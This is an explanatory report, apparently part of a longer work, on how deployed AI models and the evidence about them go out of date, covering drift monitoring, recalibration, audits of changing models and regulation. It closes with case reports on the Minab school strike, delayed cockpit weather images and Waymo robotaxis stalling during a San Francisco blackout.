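The man's expired test is harder to handle, because gaps in testing like his were common at the hospital that Oliveira and colleagues studied. Blocking every recommendation during those gaps could interrupt doctors constantly, mostly about patients whose kidneys had not changed. A designer could show the test's age on every recommendation, warn only when the drug's dose depends on kidney function, and block only when the patient also has an infection or another reason to expect a change. If a doctor overrides the block because a newer result exists, the system should look for that result and recalculate the dose.

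## How deployed models and the evidence about them age

A dosing system can pass both checks on every patient and still get worse over the years. Each blood test may be recent and each patient may resemble the training patients, but the hospital changes its laboratory, record-keeping and treatments while the model stays the same. The time since developers last trained or validated the model is therefore another data age, and it applies to every recommendation the model makes.

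### How quickly models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured this ageing on 32 datasets. They used four standard kinds of model: linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. The models predicted the next day's weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers simulated thousands of deployments:

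1. Pick a random date t₀ and train the model on the year of data before it.
2. Measure the model's mean squared error (MSE) on test data from that time.
3. Measure it again on data from dT days later.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one.

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) ÷ MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so a typical error is about 41% larger.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, but the figure is hard to use because they don't say how large or lasting the degradation had to be to count. The figure also doesn't cover language models, and it mostly describes two kinds of prediction, since 26 of the 32 datasets are about flight delays or share prices.

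Models differed in how they aged. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. The researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so no obvious change in the data would have warned a user. Some models kept a low median error while their errors became more variable, and others had errors that rose and fell in a yearly cycle.

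Vela and colleagues also calculate the probability that a model of a given age still has less than double its original squared error. This probability is the model equivalent of S(τ) for a fact, so a designer could use it to set the model's validity window. The window would apply only to that model and dataset. It should come from the measured curve, because a constant hazard rate doesn't fit a model that works for a year and then fails.

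Some models age slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC for telling patients who died from those who survived was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The best score, 0.881, came from the model trained on 2013 data.

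### What goes wrong in clinical use

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, also tracked *calibration*, which is how well predicted risks match actual outcomes. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. The study covers four AI systems at one large healthcare organization over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

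| System | AUROC: validation → after month 6 | Calibration slope: validation → after month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

Calibration also worsened sooner than discrimination. In the first six months, the ward system's AUROC dropped by only 0.01, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. This matters for abstention because Chow's rule relies on the stated probabilities. With a slope of 0.71 and no other miscalibration, a stated probability of 95% would correspond to an actual probability of about 89%, so a system with a 95% requirement would answer many cases it should decline.

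Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or late. Changes in patient demographics were much more weakly associated with the decline. If missing or late inputs are the cause, part of the ageing comes from individual inputs going stale, and checking the age of each input would catch some of it. But the study shows only associations, and it comes from one author at one organization, with the systems anonymised.

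A model's performance can also change because the outcome becomes more or less common. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to flag the 10% of its patients most likely to die or need hospital care within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues examined about 28 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025). Among flagged patients, 18.3% had the outcome for scores from 2016, compared with 14.3% for scores from 2020. This share did not change significantly between 2016 and 2018, so most of the drop came around the pandemic.

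Based on the published counts, the algorithm seems to have ranked patients about as well as before. In both years, it flagged about 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. But the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans, while the algorithm still flagged 10% of all veterans. That fall alone would have lowered the share of flagged veterans who had the outcome from 18.3% to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues found that 19 of the algorithm's input variables had shifted noticeably, but retraining it without them did not reduce the drift.

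### Comparing recent inputs with a reference sample

Hospitals can look for such changes with a *drift monitor*. A typical one works as follows:

1. Keep a reference sample of inputs from a period when the model performed well, usually its validation data.
2. Collect recent inputs, either in batches, such as one month's patients, or as a continuous stream.
3. Measure how far the recent inputs differ from the reference sample.
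4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. Estimate whether the model now makes more errors.
6. Choose a response, such as retraining the model, narrowing its use or withdrawing it.

A drift monitor compares whole groups of inputs, whereas OOD scores assess one input at a time. The monitor can therefore detect a gradual change even when every patient still looks ordinary.

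A common measure for the third step is the *population stability index*, or PSI. It sorts a variable into bins and compares the share of the reference sample in each bin, q, with the recent share, r:

PSI = Σ (r − q) × ln(r ÷ q)

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) classifies a population stability index (PSI) between 0.1 and 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as high drift. These cut-offs can miss a change in a small group. If children rise from 1% to 5% of a hospital's patients, a PSI with one bin for children and one for adults is only 0.066. The monitor would raise no alert while five times as many patients like the nine-year-old boy received adult doses.

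PSI treats each variable separately, so it can also miss a new combination of familiar values. Developers can detect this with a *domain classifier*, a second model trained to tell reference inputs from recent ones. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the two groups differ. Williams and colleagues got 0.70 when they compared emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 with those from the next six years.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

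Inputs can change a lot without causing errors. If a hospital opens a clinic for healthy 30-year-olds, the age distribution will shift and the dosing model will probably make fewer mistakes, because those patients are easy cases. With enough records, a statistical test will also detect differences too small to matter.

Williams and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia will admit. The population stability index (PSI) for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023. Yet in 2018, the original model did about as well as versions they kept retraining. An alarm set at a PSI of 0.25 would have sounded in almost every quarter, starting well before the model had a serious problem.

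When the problem came, it barely affected the original model's AUROC, which averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly higher than the 0.860 on its 2016–2017 data. But the model's forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost zero on the earlier data. The comparison is somewhat unfair because developers had fitted the model to that earlier data. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, which can stay good while the bed forecast is wrong. The hospital had about 208 emergency visits a day, so if every predicted probability were 5 percentage points too high, the ranking would be unchanged but the forecast would be about ten beds too high.

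The opposite case, a harmful change with no visible shift in inputs, is more dangerous. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, a model trained on earlier patients will overestimate the risk. Here p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, which is the reverse of covariate shift.

*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* may show that a model can be poorly calibrated on later patients even when its inputs haven't shifted. When researchers applied the finished model to 152 later patients, AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was only 0.58. They found no significant change in the model's six inputs or in how common the outcome was, but with so few patients, the tests could easily have missed a moderate shift in the inputs.

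*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* also found, using survey data, that ranking held up better than calibration. A model of severe tooth loss from 2016 had nearly the same AUROC in 2024 (0.850, down from 0.864), but the number of people with severe tooth loss was only 79% of what it predicted.

### Controlling false alarms in a stream

A monitor that runs repeatedly will eventually raise a false alarm. If a hospital tests for drift every week at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, assuming the tests are independent. The hospital could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, but each test would then be less likely to detect real drift. A monitor with no planned end date also has no fixed number of tests to divide by.

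A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. One way to build it is to keep a running score that behaves like a gambler's money. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 5%. The score starts at 1, and each time the hospital learns whether a recommendation was right, the monitor multiplies the score by 4.8 after an error and by 0.8 after a correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

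0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1

so the bet is fair, and at a lower error rate it loses money on average. A gambler who only makes such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. If the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over its whole lifetime.

If the score is near 1 when the error rate jumps to 20%, the alarm typically comes after about 22 cases. If the rate rises to only 10%, this monitor will probably miss the change, because the score's losses after correct answers outweigh its gains after errors. Smaller bets (multiplying the score by 1.95 after an error and 0.95 after a correct answer) would detect a 10% rate after roughly 145 cases. A designer therefore has to decide in advance the smallest change worth detecting, or run several bets at once and average their scores.

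### Monitoring without labels

The running score needs a *label*, meaning the right answer, for each case. Labels may arrive late or never, and when they are late, the monitor's own evidence is out of date. In Kopanitsa's study, labels took one to three days for deterioration on the wards and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a sequential test whose null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred. It compares the current error rate with the rate under normal conditions, so a change in inputs alone is not a reason for an alarm. Prediction-powered methods in general get by with few labels by letting another model guess the rest:

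estimated error = error according to the guesses + average correction from cases with true labels

Suppose the error rate over 10,000 cases is 4% when calculated from guessed labels. A doctor checks 200 of these cases and finds a true error rate of 9%, while the guessed labels for the same 200 give 5%. Adding the difference of 4 percentage points raises the estimate for all 10,000 cases to 8%. This correction is valid only if the doctor chooses the 200 cases at random.

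Other monitors use no labels. *Disagreement-based* monitors compare the deployed model with alternatives that fit the training data about equally well. If the alternatives start to give different answers, the training data probably doesn't determine the right answers for the new inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that existing disagreement-based monitors need access to the training data after deployment and have no guarantee against false alarms from harmless shifts. Its method, D3M, doesn't need the training data during monitoring. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data change, D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones.

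Every monitor without labels needs assumptions of this kind. If the model and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, so does the distribution of its outputs. The monitor then receives the same kind of data whether or not the right answers have changed, so it can't detect the new treatment that halved the death rate. A hospital that relies on such a monitor should still check a small random sample of cases against the truth.

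### Retraining, narrowing or withdrawing a model

Kopanitsa recommends that hospitals decide before deployment how they will respond to an alarm. The options in the study include correcting the workflow and recalibrating, retraining, suspending or retiring the model. The right choice depends on the cause of the alarm, and the table lists suggested responses to different causes.

| What staff find | Suitable response |
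|---|---|
| Inputs are missing or late | Repair the data feed, since retraining would fit the model to the fault |
| Ranking is still good, but risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate, which adjusts the probabilities to match recent outcomes |
| Errors occur mainly in one group of patients | Narrow the model's use and send that group to a person |
| Inputs now relate differently to outcomes | Retrain and validate again |
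| Errors are serious and nobody can fix them quickly | Suspend or withdraw the model |

In the Australian simulation, retraining every six months cut the average error from 7.4 beds a day to 4.0, and retraining every three months was no better. The error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all the earlier data each time, which may have given recent changes too little weight.

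A model can also distort the data later used to retrain it. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient with a good outcome. A model retrained on many such records may learn to rate these patients as low-risk. Retraining also changes the confidence scores, so the designer has to set the abstention threshold again.

Fixed limits can make the decision to withdraw a model less arbitrary. *AEGIS* presents a governance system for medical AI that updates over time and applies it to a sepsis model. The system rejects a version of the model if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is below 0.65 on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. The limit for clinical review is 0.66. If about 300 of those patients have sepsis, the two limits are three patients apart, so chance could easily determine whether a version is reviewed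 or rejected. A fixed test set also ages, so a model can keep passing it after current patients have changed.

### When published evidence about AI goes out of date

A hospital that chooses a model from published studies may be reading about outdated models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 35 of the studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the tested models. Only three clearly repeated part of their tests on a successor, and only seven identified the exact version they had tested.

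Iacono chose the studies for variety, with help from a language model, so these figures don't describe the field as a whole. But the paper cites a larger audit, *Frontier Lag*, which covered more than 18,000 records and also found a substantial gap between the models in published studies and the best ones available.

An old model doesn't make a study wrong. Iacono therefore proposes to judge each claim by how much it depends on the current state of the technology:

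| Type of claim | Example | How quickly it may go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | AI can or can't do a task | Quickly, after a major new model |
| Behaviour of a product | How often it refuses, or what it costs | Quickly, when the product or its settings change |
| Pattern of errors | Overconfidence on a certain kind of question | Varies, since the pattern may outlast the score |
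| Effect on people and institutions | Whether students trust the tool | Often slowly |

In the scheme Iacono describes, researchers would state exactly which model they tested and when, and name the events that call for a review, such as a new version or the retirement of the old one. For an important claim that is likely to change, they would choose a small set of cases in advance and rerun them on the new model. This takes much less work than repeating the study, but a small set can miss a moderate change. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 50 random cases can vary by 8 percentage points by chance. Iacono acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions.

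### Audits of models that providers can change

An audit is also evidence from a particular date, and a customer who uses a model through its provider's servers can't stop the provider from changing it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to invest in a startup and how much. Each comparison used the same pitch and changed only the founder's name and university. The study covers sixteen *model-runs* between September 2025 and October 2026, each a full test of one model on one date.

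Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs. Facchini doesn't claim this is unfair, only that an audit could measure it. A year after the first test, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but the extra funding it gave elite graduates had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and it no longer favored founders with French names.

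The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is moderate. A joint test of nine effects found a significant difference (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates grew noticeably in five weeks while its name stayed the same, and Facchini can't tell whether that was a real change or ordinary variation between runs. Three models disappeared in a year, which is stronger evidence that audits expire because it doesn't depend on a statistical test.

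An old audit can mislead after a model is replaced. When one DeepSeek model was succeeded by another, the gap in funding amounts between elite and other graduates shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000 among founders who got funding. But the gap in how often the two groups got funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the check on amounts would have reported an improvement.

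Facchini also read the public terms and documentation of six companies that supply or host these models. No contract guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The documentation promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and in the two cases Facchini could check, customers got three months instead of six. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026 and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Private contracts with large customers may be stricter.

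Facchini's main remedy is to run a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a new version, which is a form of event-based invalidation. Customers would also record which model answered each request. They would still need a fixed expiry date and regular tests with the same prompts to handle unannounced changes.

### What regulators require

Once its high-risk rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. If the system uses another company's language model, that company controls changes to the model, and Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for those changes. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but updates that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not.

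The Act as adopted in 2024 sets expiry dates for certificates, but not for models or their validation data. A certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and at most four for the other high-risk uses listed in the Act. The assessor can renew it after a reassessment. Most of those other uses, including hiring, need only the provider's own assessment, so they have no certificate to expire. EU medical-device law, as adopted in 2017, also requires monitoring after sale and limits certificates to five years.

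In the United States, a device manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. However, FDA clearance has no expiry date, and no general rule requires manufacturers to repeat validation on a schedule.

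New York City comes closest to limiting how long evidence about a model stays valid. According to Facchini, an independent bias audit of a hiring tool counts there for up to a year. That would have been too long for three of the four models in the study. The five-year limit on certificates is longer still, and Kopanitsa's four systems began to lose calibration within a few months. A hospital that wants a useful expiry date for its dosing model will have to set one itself.

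## Case reports: old targeting data, delayed weather images and dark traffic lights

A hospital that sets an expiry date for its dosing model must also decide what happens after that date. Before a US missile strike on a school in Iran, commanders reportedly approved targets despite warnings that the records needed checking. Two aircraft crashed while carrying weather displays that understated the age of their images. During a power cut in San Francisco, driverless cars sent requests for human help faster than people could respond, and some blocked streets while they waited. The weather displays did not use AI, but the evidence about them is the strongest because accident investigators published their findings.

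### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in September. By then the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators had just concluded that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

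The site's history is well established because anyone can check it against commercial satellite images. Straight Arrow News reports that the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard formed one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, of people standing in front of the walled-off school.

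Reports of the death toll differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the Minab prosecutor's final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Aydogan (2026) of the Anadolu Agency. But the Iranian daily Kayhan gives 168 as the total, including about 120 pupils, so the total may have been misreported as the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a toll of at least 175, which Iranian authorities gave to the New York Times.

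### Reported findings and disputed causes

Most of what is known about why the strike happened comes from anonymous sources. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the US at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the US role with two sources of its own. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the Times report, officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

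Bloomberg then reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main database planners use to develop targets. The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

In July, CNN reported that the databases contained warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said this was for "expediency" and contributed directly to the strike on the school. Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every fixed site.

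Bloomberg's September article focuses on Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data for military planners. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said some Central Command staff had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality.

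CNN reports that commanders had warnings and set them aside, while Bloomberg reports that staff were waiting for software to produce a warning. Both accounts can be true of different people, but it is unclear whether anyone using Maven could see the warnings stored in the databases. According to one person familiar with the matter, Palantir has added a feature since the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was faulty.

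The reported ages of the data are also hard to reconcile. The Decoder cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch. If the figure is right, the image already showed a school, and the outdated part was the database entry, which still classified the building as military. In that case, newer images would not have helped unless someone compared them with that entry.

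An official report could settle some of these questions, but the Pentagon has not released one. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, still listed the causes as undisclosed. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report within 30 days of completion, but this deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the report complete.

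### Where an enforced expiry could have intervened

If the anonymous accounts are right, the Pentagon already had an age check, but it failed open. An enforced expiry would have kept the school off the target list until someone verified what the building was used for. The December 2025 image would probably have been enough to show that the building was no longer part of the base.

If the analyst's tool had been connected to the target database, event-based invalidation could have suspended the record in response to the 2019 note, almost seven years before the strike. This method doesn't require anyone to choose the right validity window, but the system must recognise that the note and the target record refer to the same building.

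People reportedly looked at the building several times without correcting its classification. If each review had reset the age of the data, the record would have seemed current and passed an expiry check. The age should reset only when someone verifies the fact that matters, in this case who uses the building. The date of the target list doesn't show how old the data is, since planners can compile a new list from very old records.

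The order in which analysts updated the records also matters, because the chance that a record is out of date depends on its age as well as how quickly the site changes. Suppose a missile launcher moves at a rate of 0.1 a day and someone saw it yesterday, while a building's use changes at a rate of 0.02 a year and nobody has checked it for ten years. Multiplying hazard rate by age gives 0.1 for the launcher and 0.2 for the building, so the building is more likely to have changed. About 18 in 100 such buildings would have. These rates are invented, and a military planner would also consider the threat from each site, but a system that ranks records only by how quickly sites change will put mobile sites first and neglect old records of fixed ones.

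No expiry rule can stop commanders who have the authority to waive it. Doctors correctly override many drug alerts, and commanders might also have found that most old records were still accurate, which would make a warning easier to dismiss. A hard stop that requires approval from someone outside the planning team would be harder to bypass. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might have provided that approval, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and according to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

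Enforcement would also have taken time that the plan didn't allow. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If checking one record took an analyst two hours, 1,000 records would take 50 analysts 40 hours each. Commanders would have had to postpone the attack or strike fewer targets on the first day. Avoiding that delay was the reported reason for setting the warnings aside.

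### A weather image labelled one minute old

Pilots in the US can receive images from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars. A provider combines scans from many radars into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to the cockpit labeled with an age. In a safety alert issued in June 2012 and revised in December 2015, the NTSB warned that this age is the time since the provider assembled the mosaic. The scans in it are always older because they take time to reach the provider, and a new mosaic may contain no new scan from some radars.

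Suppose a provider assembles a mosaic at 12:00 from one scan made at 11:57 and another made at 11:52. At 12:01, the cockpit display shows an age of one minute because it counts from the assembly time, but the weather in the picture is four minutes old in one area and nine in another. Dating a dose recommendation from its calculation instead of from the blood test is the same error.

In extreme cases, the oldest scan can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates, though the NTSB does not believe such gaps are typical. The gaps were smaller in the two fatal accidents the alert describes.

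The first was a helicopter crash near Brownsville, Tennessee, on 25 March 2010. About halfway through the flight, the pilot received one weather image, labeled about one minute old, but the weather in it was about five minutes old. The image showed severe weather about 7 miles from the base where he was trying to land, when it was just reaching the base. If he had trusted the label and allowed for one minute of movement at the pace these figures imply, he would have placed the storm more than 5 miles away.

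The second accident happened on 19 December 2011, when a small Piper aeroplane broke up in the air near Bryan, Texas. The pilot and four passengers died, according to AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*. The last three weather images the pilot probably received would probably each have been labelled one minute old, but the conditions they showed were about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. His display probably showed him clear of the rain when he flew into it.

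A forecast warning in force that evening described a line of storms moving at 45 knots. At that speed, a storm travels 0.75 nautical miles in one minute and 6 in eight minutes, so the label could have led a pilot to misplace it by more than 5 nautical miles. Correcting for the storms' movement would not have been enough, because a new area of rain was forming and intensifying beside the line, and an old image can't show rain that formed after the scan.

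The label's contribution to the Texas crash is uncertain. The final accident report, reproduced in Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CEN12FA108*, lists the pilot's reliance on outdated radar images as a contributing factor. But it gives their age as "a couple of minutes", compared with six to almost eight in the alert. The pilot's GPS manual also warned that the images were not real-time and were suitable only for long-range planning. A controller had described the nearby storms to him and, about two minutes before radar contact was lost, told him he was heading into heavy weather. An accurate age might have persuaded him to keep further from the storms earlier in the flight, but nobody can establish that it would have.

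An automatic expiry based on the displayed age would not have protected against this. With a five-minute window, an image labelled one minute old would stay valid for another four minutes, even if its contents were already eight minutes old. The display would need to count from the oldest scan in the image, or at least from the oldest one near the aircraft's route. The NTSB also said it knew of no official guidance that discussed how far the displayed age could differ from the actual age, so a pilot could not have looked up the difference.

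Pilots can partly compensate by staying well away from thunderstorms. AOPA's safety institute recommends at least 20 nautical miles. A storm moving at 45 knots covers 15 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so that distance would be enough even with the extreme 20-minute gap, unless a new storm forms on the route.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2025, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

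According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. The company attributes the wider gridlock mainly to the outage.

The early hours of the blackout went fairly smoothly. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the difficulties grew as it lasted into the evening, when the cars made more and more remote checks. At 4 p.m., the company was still telling journalists its service was running. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text the mayor sent Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the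 service at 6 p.m.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One car may account for several of these stops. GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation reports that about 60 cars had to be moved by hand and that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. In January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator only that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

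Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the evidence about the backlog. But the software determined how often the cars asked for help and where they stopped while they waited, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### How simultaneous abstentions overwhelm people

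When a car asks for confirmation, it abstains until a person answers, and a blackout makes many cars ask at once.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 500 cars on the road and ten remote workers. Each worker takes one minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal evening, each car asks for help once in 100 minutes of driving, so the fleet makes about five requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. During a blackout, each car asks once in 25 minutes. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would make 20 requests a minute, twice as many as the workers can answer.

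The queue then grows, and cars in the queue stop making new requests. It settles when the cars still driving make only as many requests as the workers can answer:

cars still driving = requests answered per minute × driving minutes between requests = 10 × 25 = 250

The other 250 cars are stopped, for about 25 minutes per request. With four times as many requests, the fleet has gone from almost no waiting to having half its cars stopped. Real conditions would probably be worse, because stopped cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

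This problem is hard to predict from past success. A fleet of only 100 cars would make at most four requests a minute during the same blackout, and ten workers could easily handle them. Waymo says it set up its confirmation checks during early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. Those outages did not test the checks with a larger fleet and far more dark signals.

San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in assistance requests. A backup is unlikely to work when it is needed if it depends on the same overloaded people.

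Where the cars wait matters as much as how long they wait, because a car stopped for half an hour in a junction can block a fire engine, while one at the kerb is only a nuisance. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that these stops show why the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard.

A hospital could overload its reviewers in the same way. Suppose its laboratory system fails for two days and the creatinine results of 400 patients pass their 48-hour limit. The dosing system then refers every case to a pharmacist. At five minutes each, the reviews would take one pharmacist about 33 hours. Each referral would follow the rules, but patients near the end of the queue would get no useful review. The hospital would need to rank the cases by urgency, call in more staff, or agree in advance on a safe interim dose for stable patients.

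### What Waymo changed

Waymo announced updates that give its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. In the example, either halving the requests or doubling the staff would raise the number of cars that can keep driving from 250 to 500, though with no spare capacity.

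Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. This would have little effect on safety if remote workers were mostly confirming what the cars already planned to do, but if they were preventing dangerous crossings, the update would reduce blocked streets and increase the risk of crashes. Judging this requires knowing how often workers overruled the cars, which Waymo's account does not include.

Under Chow's rule, the harm of abstaining depends on the length of the queue. A ten-second pause for confirmation is worthwhile even if it prevents very few errors, but a 25-minute stop in a junction is not. A car that receives the current waiting time could request confirmation only when its uncertainty is high, and pull over if an answer is unlikely to come soon. The company could also suspend new trips as soon as the queue reaches a set limit, without waiting for complaints from the city.

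Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help, but a company is unlikely to keep enough people on call for the largest emergency it can imagine, so the cars also need a fallback that is safe when no remote operator responds.

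It is too early to know whether the update works. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes more gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. This suggests that a fix for dark signals leaves other causes of simultaneous stops in place, but it doesn't show that the update failed, because a holiday crowd is a different problem from a blackout. According to GSMinfo, the city now keeps robotaxis away from large events, which limits the conditions they operate in instead of relying on their fallback.

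### Why the remedies differ, and why three cases give no rates

| Case | Safeguard | Why it was not enough | Suitable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab strike | Warnings on old records, according to CNN's sources | Commanders could proceed without a new check | Keep expired targets off the list until someone verifies their use |
| Cockpit weather | An age displayed with each image | The age was counted from the assembly of the image | Count from the oldest scan |
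| San Francisco outage | Cars asked a person when unsure | Too many cars asked at once | Limit requests or cars on the road, and wait outside traffic |

A remedy for one of these failures can be useless or harmful in another. Strictly enforcing an age limit would not have helped the pilots, because the system would have applied the limit to the wrong age. At Central Command, it could have caused a backlog like Waymo's if hundreds of target records had expired just before the attack and only a few analysts were available to check them. An accurate age would not have changed much at Minab if the information was "obviously old", as one of CNN's sources put it.

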